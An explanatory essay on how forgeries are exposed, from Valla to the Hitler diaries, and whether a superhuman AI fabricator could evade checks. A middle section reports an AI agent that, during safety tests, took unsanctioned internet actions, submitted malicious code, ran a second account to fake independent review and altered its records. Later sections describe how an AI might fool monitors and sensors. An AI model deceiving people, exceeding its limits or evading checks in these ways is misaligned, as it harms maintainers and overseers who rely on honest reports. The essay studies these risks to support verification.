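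These rules would have made Parmalat's forgery much harder, but an employee at the right bank can still be dishonest. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts for the German payments company Wirecard were false, and each linked them to one of its own employees. An auditor may therefore have to confirm a large balance with someone unconnected to the person who signed the document.

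The safety officer needs the same caution when she telephones the inspector about a certificate. If she uses the number printed on the certificate, the forger may answer, so she should find the inspector's number somewhere the manager could not have changed it. Comparing the inspector's signature with older certificates in the plant's files is unreliable for the same reason, since the forger may have made those too. This happened when experts compared the forged Hitler diaries with handwriting samples that turned out to be by the same forger.

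### An AI agent with two accounts

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to create a reviewer that would appear independent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

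That agent mistakenly connected its exercise with a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and submitted a change containing hidden malicious code. According to Reuters (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent used its account to deny that anything was wrong. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to support the first and press the project's maintainer to accept the change.

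Extracts from the institute's technical report show that the agent tried to make this second opinion look independent. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to post the comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would not seem coordinated. The second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and the first then thanked it for its "independent verification". The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) describes the same exchange and adds that the agent wrote in Danish to deceive a Danish-speaking maintainer.

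When Demir challenged the agent, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it claimed to have accidentally left the malicious code in the change after private testing. That excuse conflicted with its claim that the change was harmless, which gave anyone who read the whole exchange a reason to be suspicious.

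Demir told Reuters that the replies had made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help assess it. The test and Claude's assessment both supported his original conclusion. Claude and the agent's model came from the same company, so they might have shared some weaknesses, but the test did not depend on either model's opinion. The maintainer then confirmed that the change was malicious and rejected it. The institute's summary credits a human maintainer, but the later reports show that Demir had warned him first.

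The institute says its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. It also stresses that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The public cannot buy the models in the form the institute tested. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits, but agents also took unsanctioned actions when the prompt was correct. The institute neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor specifically forbade it.

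It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. Its reasoning sometimes suggested that it did, and sometimes that it thought everything was part of the exercise.

Outside researchers disagree about what the incident means. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people had asked an AI system to hack and it did. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made this possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the agents' behaviour itself more seriously, because models from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Their views are compatible, since the institute's choices could have made the deception possible without determining its form.

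### What the targets could check

In each case there was a source that the fabricator did not fully control, but the targets were not equally able to use it:

| Target | Source that could have revealed the truth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Abwehr | Spies MI5 had missed, or air reconnaissance | MI5 caught nearly all the spies, and the British built dummies for aircraft to see |
| SOE | Agents returning in person | The Germans made excuses, and London distrusted the two who escaped |
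| Parmalat's auditors | Bank of America | They accepted a forged reply |
| The software maintainer | The code itself | Demir ran it, and the maintainer rejected it |

The maintainer had the easiest task because anyone with the right skills could examine the disputed code, however many accounts vouched for it. The Abwehr could not inspect the army in England, and the auditors could learn what was in the bank account only from the bank. The safety officer is in a position more like theirs than the maintainer's, because she cannot see inside the vessel while it is running.

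The targets also had different interests. Abwehr officers and SOE's Dutch section both gained from having a successful network, and an audit firm depends on fees from the company it examines. Demir had no reason to want the malicious change accepted, but he risked embarrassment if he accused an innocent developer, which may be why the agent's replies made him hesitate.

People know about these four deceptions because someone exposed the fabrication or the winning side published its records. They are therefore not a representative sample, and they cannot show how often warning signs appear or outside checks succeed.

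The cases in this section leave out honest sources that someone wrongly rejected. Soviet intelligence made that mistake with the Cambridge Five, a group of British men who spied for it. One of them, Anthony Blunt, worked inside MI5. The historian Christopher Andrew writes that Blunt supplied so much information that Moscow began to think it was too good to be true. In 1943 Moscow concluded that all five were part of a British deception, and it did not accept that their intelligence was genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings.

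## How historical forgeries were exposed

Parmalat's forged letter was exposed when someone asked the bank about it. Often the supposed author is dead or out of reach, so a checker must instead look for a *slip*, a detail in the fabrication that contradicts something the checker can find out. This search, called a *consistency check*, compares an item with itself, with other records or with physical fact.

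The slips that exposed well-known forgeries were mostly of four kinds:

- language or facts from the wrong period
- materials of the wrong age
- contradictions with records that other people held
- physical traces of how the forger made the item.

Checkers also become suspicious when an item has no *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who has handled it since. Missing provenance is a reason for doubt rather than a slip, because it doesn't contradict anything.

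### A Roman decree with the wrong words

The Donation of Constantine was a decree in which the emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century, seemed to give the pope authority over Rome and the western part of his empire. It probably dates from the eighth century. Pope Leo IX cited it in 1054 in a dispute with the patriarch of Constantinople, and later popes used it to support their claims to political power.

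Lorenzo Valla, an Italian priest and an expert on Latin, argued in 1440 that the decree was forged. His *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, which Christopher Coleman translated into English in 1922, bases much of its argument on single words. In the decree, the emperor claims to have consulted his "satraps", but satraps were governors in the Persian empire, and Valla knew of no Roman decree that gave the title to Roman officials. The decree also ranks Constantinople among the chief seats of the church, although the city did not yet have that name at the decree's supposed date.

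Valla also argued from missing evidence. If popes had ruled the West from Constantine's time, they would have issued coins, and some should have survived. Nobody had found any, although coins of the emperors were common.

The forger wrote the Latin of his own time and probably did not know how far it differed from the Latin of Constantine's. Few of his readers would have known either. By Valla's day, scholars had recovered and compared enough ancient texts to notice when a word came from the wrong period.

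Valla had a motive to discredit the Donation, because he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with Pope Eugenius IV over territory in Italy. That might be a reason to distrust him, but readers could check his point about the word "satrap" against other Roman texts. Others had doubted the decree before him, including the emperor Otto III in 1001, and the scholar Nicholas of Cusa noticed a few years before Valla that it did not fit other records. Valla's exposure of the forgery took time to have an effect. Ulrich von Hutten first printed the *Discourse* in 1517, and some Catholic writers defended the Donation for decades after that.

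### Notebooks from the wrong decade

In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi souvenirs, had forged all sixty volumes. *Stern*'s publisher had paid 9.3 million marks for them since early 1981, and the *Stern* reporter Gerd Heidemann had kept much of the money.

Kujau tied his forgery to a true story. In April 1945 an aircraft carrying chests out of Berlin crashed near the Czechoslovak border, and Hitler's pilot later wrote that Hitler had mourned the loss of valuable documents on board. Heidemann went to East Germany and found the graves of the crew. The graves were good evidence of the crash, but they would have been there whether or not anyone had rescued diaries from it.

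The contents of the diaries also seemed genuine because they agreed with standard histories. Kujau had copied most of the entries from published works, mainly a collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations edited by the historian Max Domarus. He copied some of Domarus's mistakes too, which later helped expose him.

Kujau took much less trouble over materials. He bought cheap notebooks in East Berlin, thinned modern ink with water, and poured tea on the pages to age them. After *Stern*'s press conference of 25 April, the German Federal Archives examined several complete volumes. The paper glowed under ultraviolet light, which old paper should not do, and one binding contained a polyester that nobody had made before 1953. Another laboratory test measured how much chloride had evaporated from the ink, and showed that the diaries had been written within the previous two years. Kujau might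 have found wartime notebooks if he had looked harder, but he had no obvious way to make new ink pass for forty-year-old ink in such a test.

The German government announced on 6 May that the diaries were fakes, less than two weeks after the press conference. *Stern* could have found this out in 1981, but its publisher had decided to keep the diaries away from scientists and historians until it had bought every volume. By then, *Stern* had published extracts and newspapers in several countries had bought the rights. Two *Stern* editors lost their jobs.

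### Comparison with another forgery

*Stern* commissioned some tests before it published the Hitler diaries. In April 1982 its staff asked the Federal Archives and a former head of forensics at the Zurich police to compare the handwriting on one page with samples of Hitler's. They later hired an American examiner, Ordway Hilton, who could not read German. The experts concluded that the handwriting was genuine, and Hilton reported that there was "just no question" that one person had written both of the documents he examined.

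He was right about that. Kujau had also forged the sample, a draft telegram from Heidemann's own collection. Within days *Stern* supplied more samples, which Kujau had forged as well. Kujau had sold so many forged papers that a collector checking one was likely to compare it with another.

Suppose an examiner finds a match 95% of the time when one person wrote two documents, and 5% of the time when different people wrote them. If the sample is certainly by Hitler, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 in favour of the diary. Now suppose that, if the diary is a forgery, there is some chance that the sample is by the same forger:

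| Chance that the sample is by the same forger | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 20% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 |

A better examiner hardly helps, since at a 20% chance even one who never made a mistake would raise the ratio only from 4.1 to 5. The safety officer would likewise gain more from a sample certificate kept outside the plant's files than from a more skilled examiner.

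Hugh Trevor-Roper, a historian who had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence, accepted the forged Hitler diaries as real after someone at *Stern* wrongly told him that chemical tests had dated the paper to before the war. The quantity of material also impressed him, and he asked who would forge sixty volumes when six would do. The forger, Konrad Kujau, claimed that he had written one of the volumes in three hours. The American historian Gerhard Weinberg then gave some weight to Trevor-Roper's opinion, so their two endorsements were not independent.

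Some early warnings about the Hitler diaries came from people with first-hand knowledge of the events. In 1981 Heidemann read three entries about Hitler's visits to Wilhelm Mohnke's regiment to Mohnke, a former SS general. Mohnke told him that the troops had not yet moved into one of the barracks and that the name used for the regiment dated from later. Heidemann suggested that Hitler had written down what he planned to do, an explanation that could have excused almost any factual error in the diaries.

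A consistency check can also mislead when the forger has prepared for it. The writer David Irving denounced the Hitler diaries at the press conference, but changed his mind a few days later because the handwriting in a late volume sloped and shrank, as it might with Parkinson's disease. Hitler's doctor had diagnosed him with the disease. The slope was one of the few features of Hitler's handwriting that Kujau had copied well.

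### Letters that Niger could check

In October 2001 the CIA reported, based on information from a foreign intelligence service, that Niger planned to sell uranium to Iraq. The documents behind this claim were forged. A chronology that the CIA wrote for Congress, attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, shows how long it took for anyone to test the documents.

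In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of the uranium papers, for which her source wanted 15,000 euros. The embassy sent them to the State Department, where, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, an intelligence analyst noticed an odd-looking stamp. The uranium papers came with another document that described Iraq and Iran, which were bitter enemies, as partners in a military campaign run from Niger's embassy in Rome.

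The analyst's office offered the CIA copies but did not deliver them, and the CIA did not press for them. In January 2003, when State Department analysts warned that the papers might be forged, a CIA officer found that the agency still had no copy. It received a translation on 7 February, but the translators had removed the originals' mistakes of format and grammar, which the CIA later called "key forensic clues". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee later criticised the agency for the delay.

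The United States passed the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, in early February. The inspectors obtained real letters from several offices of Niger's government and compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of the documents. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The IAEA published his statement as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

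Officials described the errors in the Niger uranium letters to journalists. CNN (2003) reported that the president's signature on one letter looked childlike. Another letter, dated October 2000, was on paper from a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a foreign minister who, according to CNN's sources, had left office 14 years earlier, though other accounts give a shorter gap. An IAEA official quoted in Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* thought somebody had cut and pasted old letterheads and signatures. The quantity should also have raised doubts, because Niger's mines had already sold their whole output to power companies, and the same official said 500 tons could not go missing unnoticed.

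The forger does not seem to have had recent letters to copy. At least one of the errors was careless, since he could have looked up the foreign minister's name. The claim still circulated among governments for more than sixteen months because the people assessing it had not compared the papers with Niger's own correspondence.

The claim looked stronger because other governments seemed to corroborate it. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed the report of an attempted purchase, but the IAEA later explained to American diplomats that France had based its view on the same documents. Britain said it had separate evidence but, according to the CIA chronology, did not share it.

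By March 2003 the State Department had publicly accused Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy uranium from Niger, and President George W. Bush had told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The CIA accepted the inspectors' conclusion in a memo of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The invasion of Iraq began just over a week later. It is unclear how much difference the forgery made. In its chronology, the CIA insists that the uranium reports were not essential to its view that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, which rested more on purchases of aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools. The inspectors did not find that evidence convincing either.

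### Cracks in the ink

Mark Hofmann, a document dealer in Salt Lake City, was a far more careful forger than Kujau. From 1980 he sold papers about the early history of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, many of which he had forged. The most famous was a letter dated 1830 and attributed to an early follower of Joseph Smith, the church's founder. It described a white salamander guarding the golden plates from which Smith said he translated the Book of Mormon, whereas in the church's account an angel showed Smith the plates.

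Hofmann used real paper of the right age, often blank leaves from old books, and mixed his ink from old recipes. Little writing by the supposed author of the salamander letter survived, so Hofmann forged an inscription in an old prayer book for examiners to compare with the letter's handwriting. Specialists found nothing wrong with the letter. One of them was Kenneth Rendell, who had suspected the Hitler diaries as soon as he saw one.

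In 1985 Hofmann offered the Library of Congress, for about $1.5 million, what appeared to be the only surviving copy of the Oath of a Freeman, printed in Massachusetts in 1639. The library's examination did not reveal the forgery. To give the document some provenance, Hofmann had printed a different sheet with the same title, slipped it into the stock of a New York bookshop, and bought it, which gave him a genuine receipt for an "Oath of a Freeman".

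By October 1985 Mark Hofmann had taken money for documents he could not produce. He killed two people with bombs to avoid exposure, and a third bomb injured him the next day. Police then began to investigate his business, and prosecutors asked two document examiners, George Throckmorton and William Flynn, to look at the documents he had sold.

Under a microscope, the ink on many of the documents showed cracks in a pattern like alligator skin. The examiners did not find this cracking on other papers from the same period that had never passed through Hofmann's hands, which suggested that it was not simply what old ink looks like. Flynn then produced the cracks by mixing ink from old recipes and aging it with chemicals. Without this experiment, the way owners had stored the papers could still have explained the cracks.

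Hofmann had prepared for tests of paper, ink ingredients and handwriting, but he had not noticed that his ageing process altered the surface of the ink. Investigators also traced the printing plate for his forged "Oath of a Freeman" to an engraving firm, which had a record of the order under a false name. He pleaded guilty in January 1987. By then the Mormon church and private collectors had bought many of his forgeries, and historians had begun to revise their accounts of the church's origins.

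Specialists had examined the forger's work and accepted it as genuine, so their examination did not prompt this investigation. If he had paid his debts, perhaps no one would have examined the documents together, and the cracks in any single document would have meant little.

### Memos with no originals

On 8 September 2004, less than two months before a US presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast four memos that seemed to come from the files of Jerry Killian, who had commanded George W. Bush in the Texas Air National Guard and had died in 1984. The memos suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination and that Killian was under pressure to write him a favourable report.

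Bloggers questioned the memos within hours. The letters varied in width, as in print, and one memo had a small raised "th" after a number. Most typewriters in 1973 could do neither. When people retyped a memo in Microsoft Word with default settings, the line breaks and spacing almost matched the original. Several typewriter and typography experts concluded that someone had made the memos on a computer.

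Defenders of the memos had some good replies. IBM had sold typewriters with proportional spacing since the 1940s. Some machines had a key for a raised "th", and other papers from Bush's military file included a raised "th". Repeated copying and faxing had blurred the letters, making it hard to identify a typeface from their shapes.

These replies show that each feature was possible in 1973. Critics asked for one machine that Killian's office might have owned and that could produce all the features together, with spacing that closely matched Word's. Nobody has demonstrated one, which is considerable evidence of forgery. The review panel CBS appointed hired a typewriter expert who thought the memos were made on a computer, but the panel did not reach a final verdict on their authenticity. Killian's former secretary said she had not typed them, although she thought they reflected his views.

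Examiners could probably have settled the matter with an original, by testing its paper and looking for the dents that typewriter keys leave, but CBS had only copies. Its source, a retired Guard officer named Bill Burkett, said he had burned the papers after faxing copies. He first told CBS that a fellow guardsman had given them to him, then admitted that this was false and named a woman whom reporters could not trace.

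If the memos were forged, the lack of an original protected the forger from physical tests, and checkers could examine only the typography. Someone with a genuine photocopy might also be unable to produce an original, so its absence alone proves little. Burkett's change of story is stronger evidence against the memos, because an honest source would have had less reason to invent the first version.

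CBS withdrew its support for the memos on 20 September, twelve days after the broadcast, and said it could not prove they were authentic. It later dismissed the producer and asked three others to resign. The network had consulted document examiners beforehand, but one had looked mainly at the signature, and two others said they had raised doubts. CBS needed to establish the memos' authenticity before the broadcast, so critics could show that it had failed to do so without proving forgery.

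### What forgers learn from their critics

In *Forgers and Critics* (1990), the historian Anthony Grafton calls forgery the "criminal sibling" of criticism, the scholarly study of whether a text is what it appears to be. He traces both from ancient Greece to modern times and argues that each has helped the other improve. Critics develop methods because forgeries puzzle or annoy them, and forgers study those methods to find out what they have to get right. In *The House of Forgery*, a review of a later essay collection, Dunne makes the same point about security features, each of which becomes another challenge for forgers.

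Any later forger could have learned from Valla's argument about satraps to check his vocabulary. Hofmann knew that examiners tested paper and ink, and he chose both accordingly. Kujau relied on scholarship more directly, copying into his notebooks the record of Hitler's engagements that Domarus had spent years assembling.

In his history, Grafton also warns against trusting some kinds of detail that readers find reassuring. *Forgery in the ancient world* (Godfrey, 2009), a blogger's notes on the first chapter, recommends the book to anyone who takes vivid detail as a sign of an eyewitness. Kujau included such detail in the forged diaries, where Hitler mentions Eva Braun's two new puppies. Grafton also points to writers who insist they copied an ancient text word for word. Readers usually cannot check such a claim, and a writer may make it to stop them from asking questions.

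A forger can prepare only for the checks he has thought of, which is why many exposures depended on something outside the forgery. Valla used his wide knowledge of ancient texts, the IAEA used letters from Niger, and Flynn used a new observation about ink. Close reading of the item alone achieved less. The Hitler diaries were dull but mostly plausible, and the salamander letter was convincing enough to change historians' minds.

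### Late checks

The checks that exposed these items were often quick once somebody started them. People had usually been relying on the items for much longer:

| Item | Time from first known use to exposure | Time taken by the decisive check |
|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | Almost 400 years | Unknown |
| Hitler diaries | 27 months | Less than two weeks |
| Niger documents | 17 months | About four weeks |
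| Hofmann's forgeries | About six years | A few months |
| Killian memos | 12 days | First objections within hours |

Most of the delay in exposing these forgeries therefore came before anyone ran the decisive check. *Stern*'s publisher feared losing an exclusive story, and the CIA failed to collect a document that another department had offered it. Hofmann's buyers commissioned tests, but not the right ones. The Donation of Constantine is the exception, because for centuries hardly anyone had the knowledge to do what Valla did.

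Publication exposed the diaries and the memos because it showed them to people whom the fabricator and the buyers had not chosen. The safety officer cannot count on this, since few people outside the plant will ever see her inspection certificate. She also decides the same day, so a two-week test can protect her only if she keeps the plant shut while she waits. A test result that arrives after a gas release cannot undo it, whereas CBS could at least withdraw its story.

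### The forgeries nobody has found

A forgery becomes known only when someone detects it or the forger confesses. The known cases are therefore the ones that failed, and we can't tell from them whether forgers usually make mistakes.

Exposed forgeries can mislead historians about the ones that remain undetected. Suppose there are 100 forgeries, half of them careless and half careful, and that checkers catch 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. They will expose 40 careless forgeries and 5 careful ones, so 89% of the exposed forgeries will be careless. Of the 55 that remain undetected, 45 will be careful, or 82%.

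One way to estimate how many forgeries escaped detection is to compare the results of two checkers who work separately. Suppose one finds 20 forgeries in an archive, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second checker has found half of the first one's forgeries. If he also found half of all the forgeries in the archive, there are 30 in total. The two checkers found 25 between them, so they missed five. This assumes that every forgery is equally hard to detect. A very good one will tend to escape both checkers, so the real number is probably higher.

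Hofmann's career suggests why some forgeries may never be exposed. In 1997, ten years after he pleaded guilty, the auction house Sotheby's sold one of his forgeries, a supposedly newly discovered Emily Dickinson poem, to the public library in her home town of Amherst, Massachusetts. The library found out within months, partly because people already knew Hofmann's name and could trace the manuscript to him. An equally skilled forger who had never been caught would not have left that trail.

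## Would the same limits bind a superhuman fabricator?

The forger Konrad Kujau bought the wrong notebooks, and the forger Mark Hofmann overlooked the cracks in his ink. An AI system far more capable than any person might avoid both mistakes. Nobody has studied such a fabricator, so most claims about what it could do are conjecture. The exceptions are claims that follow from mathematics, such as the limit on how often anyone can guess a random number. Some people still expect any fabricator to fail eventually, because a false story has to fit more facts than its author could ever list.

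### The argument from entangled facts

The usual source for this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines showing a geologist a pebble and falsely claiming that it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might spot the lie at once because the rock was the wrong kind or not worn enough. Yudkowsky doesn't know enough about pebbles to guess what would give him away. He argues that every fact is linked to others, and that a liar can't disguise links he doesn't know about.

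One lie may also require others to support it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man explains an absence by inventing a business trip, then invents secret negotiations to avoid describing it. When his listener wants to ring his boss to thank him, the man has to claim that the boss is out of the office. New techniques can also expose a lie long after it is told. Courts have convicted rapists on genetic evidence that the men did not know they could leave. Yudkowsky accepts that many lies are never found out, but he thinks that nobody short of a god can tell a perfect lie without risk.

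In a sequel, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he argues that lies also spread from particular facts to general rules. Someone who denies that humans evolved has to misdescribe the theory of evolution, and then misdescribe what scientists mean by a theory. At the chemical plant, a manager whose false pressure log conflicted with the known rate of corrosion might have to dispute the corrosion tables, and then the safety officer's reasons for trusting any such tables.

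The sequel also includes a correction from a geologist, who told Yudkowsky that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so a geologist could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, though he could recognise one from a mountain. Yudkowsky counts this as further proof that people cannot guess the links. It also means that someone who passed off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble would probably have got away with it without knowing why.

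Yudkowsky's real-life example, in *Of Lies and Black Swan Blowups*, is Marcus Einfeld, a retired Australian judge who went to prison over lies that began with a £36 speeding fine. Einfeld had sworn that a friend was driving his car, but she had died years earlier. Yudkowsky concedes that people hear about such cases because of selective reporting, a problem that also affects the record of exposed forgeries.

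### Links that nobody follows

In comments on the original essay, readers replied that liars seldom face an expert such as a geologist. One pointed out that blatant lies often succeed because people don't care enough to check, and check badly when they do. Another added that a liar without scruples may only need to fool some people for a while. At the plant, it would be enough to fool the safety officer until she decided.

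Some lies also involve few facts that anyone could check. People can lie about their motives, for example, especially if those motives were unclear at the time. One commenter imagined an AI system that had modified itself and falsely denied that its new goals involved destroying humanity. No evidence outside the system would contradict the denial until the system acted on those goals, so people would need a way to examine the system itself.

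Other links exist but are too faint to use. Yudkowsky calculates that a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. This connects the Moon's motion to the penny in principle, but random disturbances are so much larger that no astronomer could work out from it whether the penny landed heads or tails. A commenter thought that even the pebble had fewer useful links than the essay claimed, because other forces dominate gravity inside a small stone, and an almost identical pebble might exist in a universe where gravity worked differently.

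Corrosion in the reactor vessel likewise has many effects, including slight changes in how the wall carries sound and heat. A specialist with instruments could detect some of them, but the officer has only a certificate, a summary and a chart. For her purposes, the number of effects matters less than how many of them somebody checks.

### A simple model of survival

Suppose that people make k checks on a fabrication, and that each one independently finds a slip with probability s. The fabrication passes all of them with probability

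(1 − s)ᵏ

This table gives the result for several values:

| Chance that one check finds a slip | 10 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Persistent checkers nearly always expose the fabrication in the top row, but in the bottom row even 500 checks catch only one fabrication in twenty. For an even chance of exposing a fabrication, checkers need 69 checks if s is 1% and about 6,900 if it is 0.01%. A fabricator careful enough to cut s a hundredfold therefore forces them to do about a hundred times as many checks.

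Keeping up a deception is riskier than deceiving someone once. If s is 0.1% and the officer makes ten checks on each certificate, a single forgery has a 99% chance of passing. A manager who forges one every month for ten years has to get through 1,200 checks, and his chance of passing them all is about 30%.

Passing the checks is good evidence that an item is genuine only if a forgery would probably have failed. If genuine items always pass and s is the chance that a forgery fails any one check, passing 100 checks has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, when s is 1%. When s is 0.01%, passing even 500 checks has a ratio of only 1.05. The officer cannot tell which value of s applies, because estimating it would require counting the slips in undetected forgeries.

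More checking also produces more false alarms. Defenders of the Killian memos could explain several odd features one at a time, and genuine papers have odd features too. Suppose each check wrongly reports a slip in 0.1% of genuine items. With 500 checks, 39% of genuine items will set off at least one alarm. If fabrications set off false alarms at the same rate, and each check has a further 0.01% chance of finding a real slip in them, 42% of fabrications will set off at least one alarm. An alarm is then only weak evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. The officer would still have to investigate each alarm, which may take far more work than the check that prompted it.

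### Why independence is a strong assumption

The formula assumes that a check is no less likely to succeed after earlier ones have found nothing. Real checks rarely work like this. Suppose half of all fabrications come from careless people, and each check of one of these fabrications has a 2% chance of finding a slip. No available check could find a slip in the other half. The average chance is still 1%, but just over 50% of fabrications survive 500 checks, compared with 0.7% in the table. Any such variation between fabrications makes survival more likely than the formula predicts from the average.

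Several checks may also share a weakness, as when experts compared the Hitler diaries with samples by the same forger. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* discusses a similar problem with cameras watching a diamond in a vault, an example from Christiano and colleagues. The post proposes hiding some sensors from the part of the AI system that plans its actions. That part has no reason to spend effort deceiving sensors it doesn't have to satisfy, so if the diamond is stolen, the hidden sensors' readings should differ from those of the other sensors.

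A commenter replied that one action can deceive both known and hidden cameras. If one of each looks down at the diamond and the system places a screen well below them, the screen fools the hidden camera too, even though the system had no reason to target it. Another commenter thought that adding known cameras could make hidden ones easier to fool. The system might tamper with a single known camera directly, but if there were a large grid of them, it might find it easier to make a counterfeit diamond, which would fool every camera in the room.

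Dependence between checks can also help the checker if she plans for it. Suppose that exactly one of a document's 100 details is false. If she picks a detail at random 100 times, she will sometimes check the same one twice, and her chance of finding the false one is 63%. If she instead lists all 100 details and checks each one once, she will certainly find it. Planned checks can therefore do better than independent ones, but only if her list includes the false detail.

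### Errors of skill and missing information

Greater ability should reduce s, but more for some kinds of check than for others. A sufficiently capable system could avoid slips that come from handling available information badly, such as reasoning wrongly, writing in the wrong style or forgetting an earlier lie. Other slips happen because the fabricator never had the information, and greater ability does not supply it.

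A random secret is the clearest case. If the officer and the inspector agree on a secret of b random bits, such as the results of b coin tosses, a fabricator who knows nothing about it guesses correctly with probability

2⁻ᵇ

The chance of guessing a 20-bit secret in one attempt is about one in a million. Intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because all the possible secrets are equally likely. But making 1,000 different guesses raises the chance to about one in a thousand.

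Computer scientists use secret randomness to test answerers far more powerful than themselves. *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize* gives an example in which an answerer claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways. The tester secretly picks one at random, shuffles its dots and asks which it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough answerer can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled picture gives no information about which one was picked, so any answerer will be right only half the time. A false claim would pass 20 rounds of this test about once in a million attempts.

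In Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* (2006), a man claims to be God and says he can never lose at chess as White. Nobody could play through all the possible games, but mathematicians proved in 1990 that a crowd could test such a claim with a short series of random questions, each based on the previous answer. The crowd could become as confident as it liked that he knew a winning strategy, or else expose him. The proof shows that weak checkers can sometimes catch a vastly more capable liar.

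The proof applies to claims that follow from fixed rules, which the crowd knows as well as the man does. The state of a reactor vessel does not follow from rules, so the officer cannot test it by logic alone. One of Aaronson's readers suggested an easier test, asking the man what colour underwear the reader had worn the day before. That test relies on a private memory instead of a theorem, and works if nobody recorded the fact or could infer it.

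The third kind of missing information is a physical detail that the fabricator has not measured. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a thief puts up a screen showing a false picture of the diamond, but does not know that the real stone has a tiny flaw. Comparing the picture with images from before the theft would expose him. One commenter suggested adding such a detail on purpose, such as a scratch on the camera that would be hard to copy.

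### How a fabricator could get what it lacks

A capable fabricator might infer facts that people regard as private. Yudkowsky's geologist infers a pebble's history from its surface, and an equally skilled fabricator could use the links between facts to fill gaps in a lie. A memory that a witness never wrote down may have left traces in old letters, photographs or habits. If those traces narrow the memory to four equally likely possibilities, it protects no better than a two-bit secret, and the fabricator will guess correctly a quarter of the time. We can only conjecture how much an AI system could infer. It could not infer the result of a fair coin toss that left no trace, so random secrets are safer than memories.

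It could also try to steal the information, measure it or persuade somebody to reveal it, and ability helps with all of these. If the thief in the vault has the real diamond, he doesn't even need to learn about the flaw, because he can point a camera at the diamond and show the image on his screen. Similarly, a fabricator who controlled the officer's messages could forward her difficult questions to the real inspector, return his answers unchanged and alter only his verdict.

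*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes one case in which the deception is impossible to detect, even in principle. If the thief put up the screen before anyone had seen the real diamond, there is no genuine image to compare against. The officer would face the same problem if the AI system had supplied false readings since the day the vessel was installed. The system's records would agree perfectly with one another and with every pressure reading she had ever seen from the vessel.

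Finally, the fabricator can leave out a risky detail. By not mentioning the private memory in a forged letter, the fabricator avoids making a mistake about it. To use the memory as a test, the officer has to ask about it and be able to recognise the right answer.

### Which historical slips would remain

The four kinds of slip in the historical cases were not all failures of skill or information. Some forgers had both but could not control what other people's records contained. The Parmalat forger presumably knew that the account at Bank of America did not exist, but he could not make the bank confirm that it did.

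| Slip | What the fabricator lacked | Would greater ability remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Satraps" in the Donation of Constantine | Knowledge of older Latin | Yes, because the texts are now available |
| The wrong minister on a Niger letter | A name he could have looked up | Yes |
| The format of Niger's recent letters | Genuine samples | Only if it obtained some |
| Modern binding and fresh ink in the Hitler diaries | The right materials, and a way to age ink chemically | Partly, because it would still need physical means |
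| Cracks in Hofmann's ink | Awareness of a trace his own method left | Probably |
| Bank of America's denial | Control over the bank | No, unless it could influence the bank |
| The missing check in Hubert Lauwers's radio messages | A secret that Lauwers had not revealed | No, unless it obtained the secret |

Using language or facts from the wrong period is mostly an error of skill when the forger could have looked up the right answer in a library. The eighth-century forger had no such library, so his mistake was partly due to missing information, which a modern system would have. Contradictions with other people's records are harder to remove, because removing them requires access to those records.

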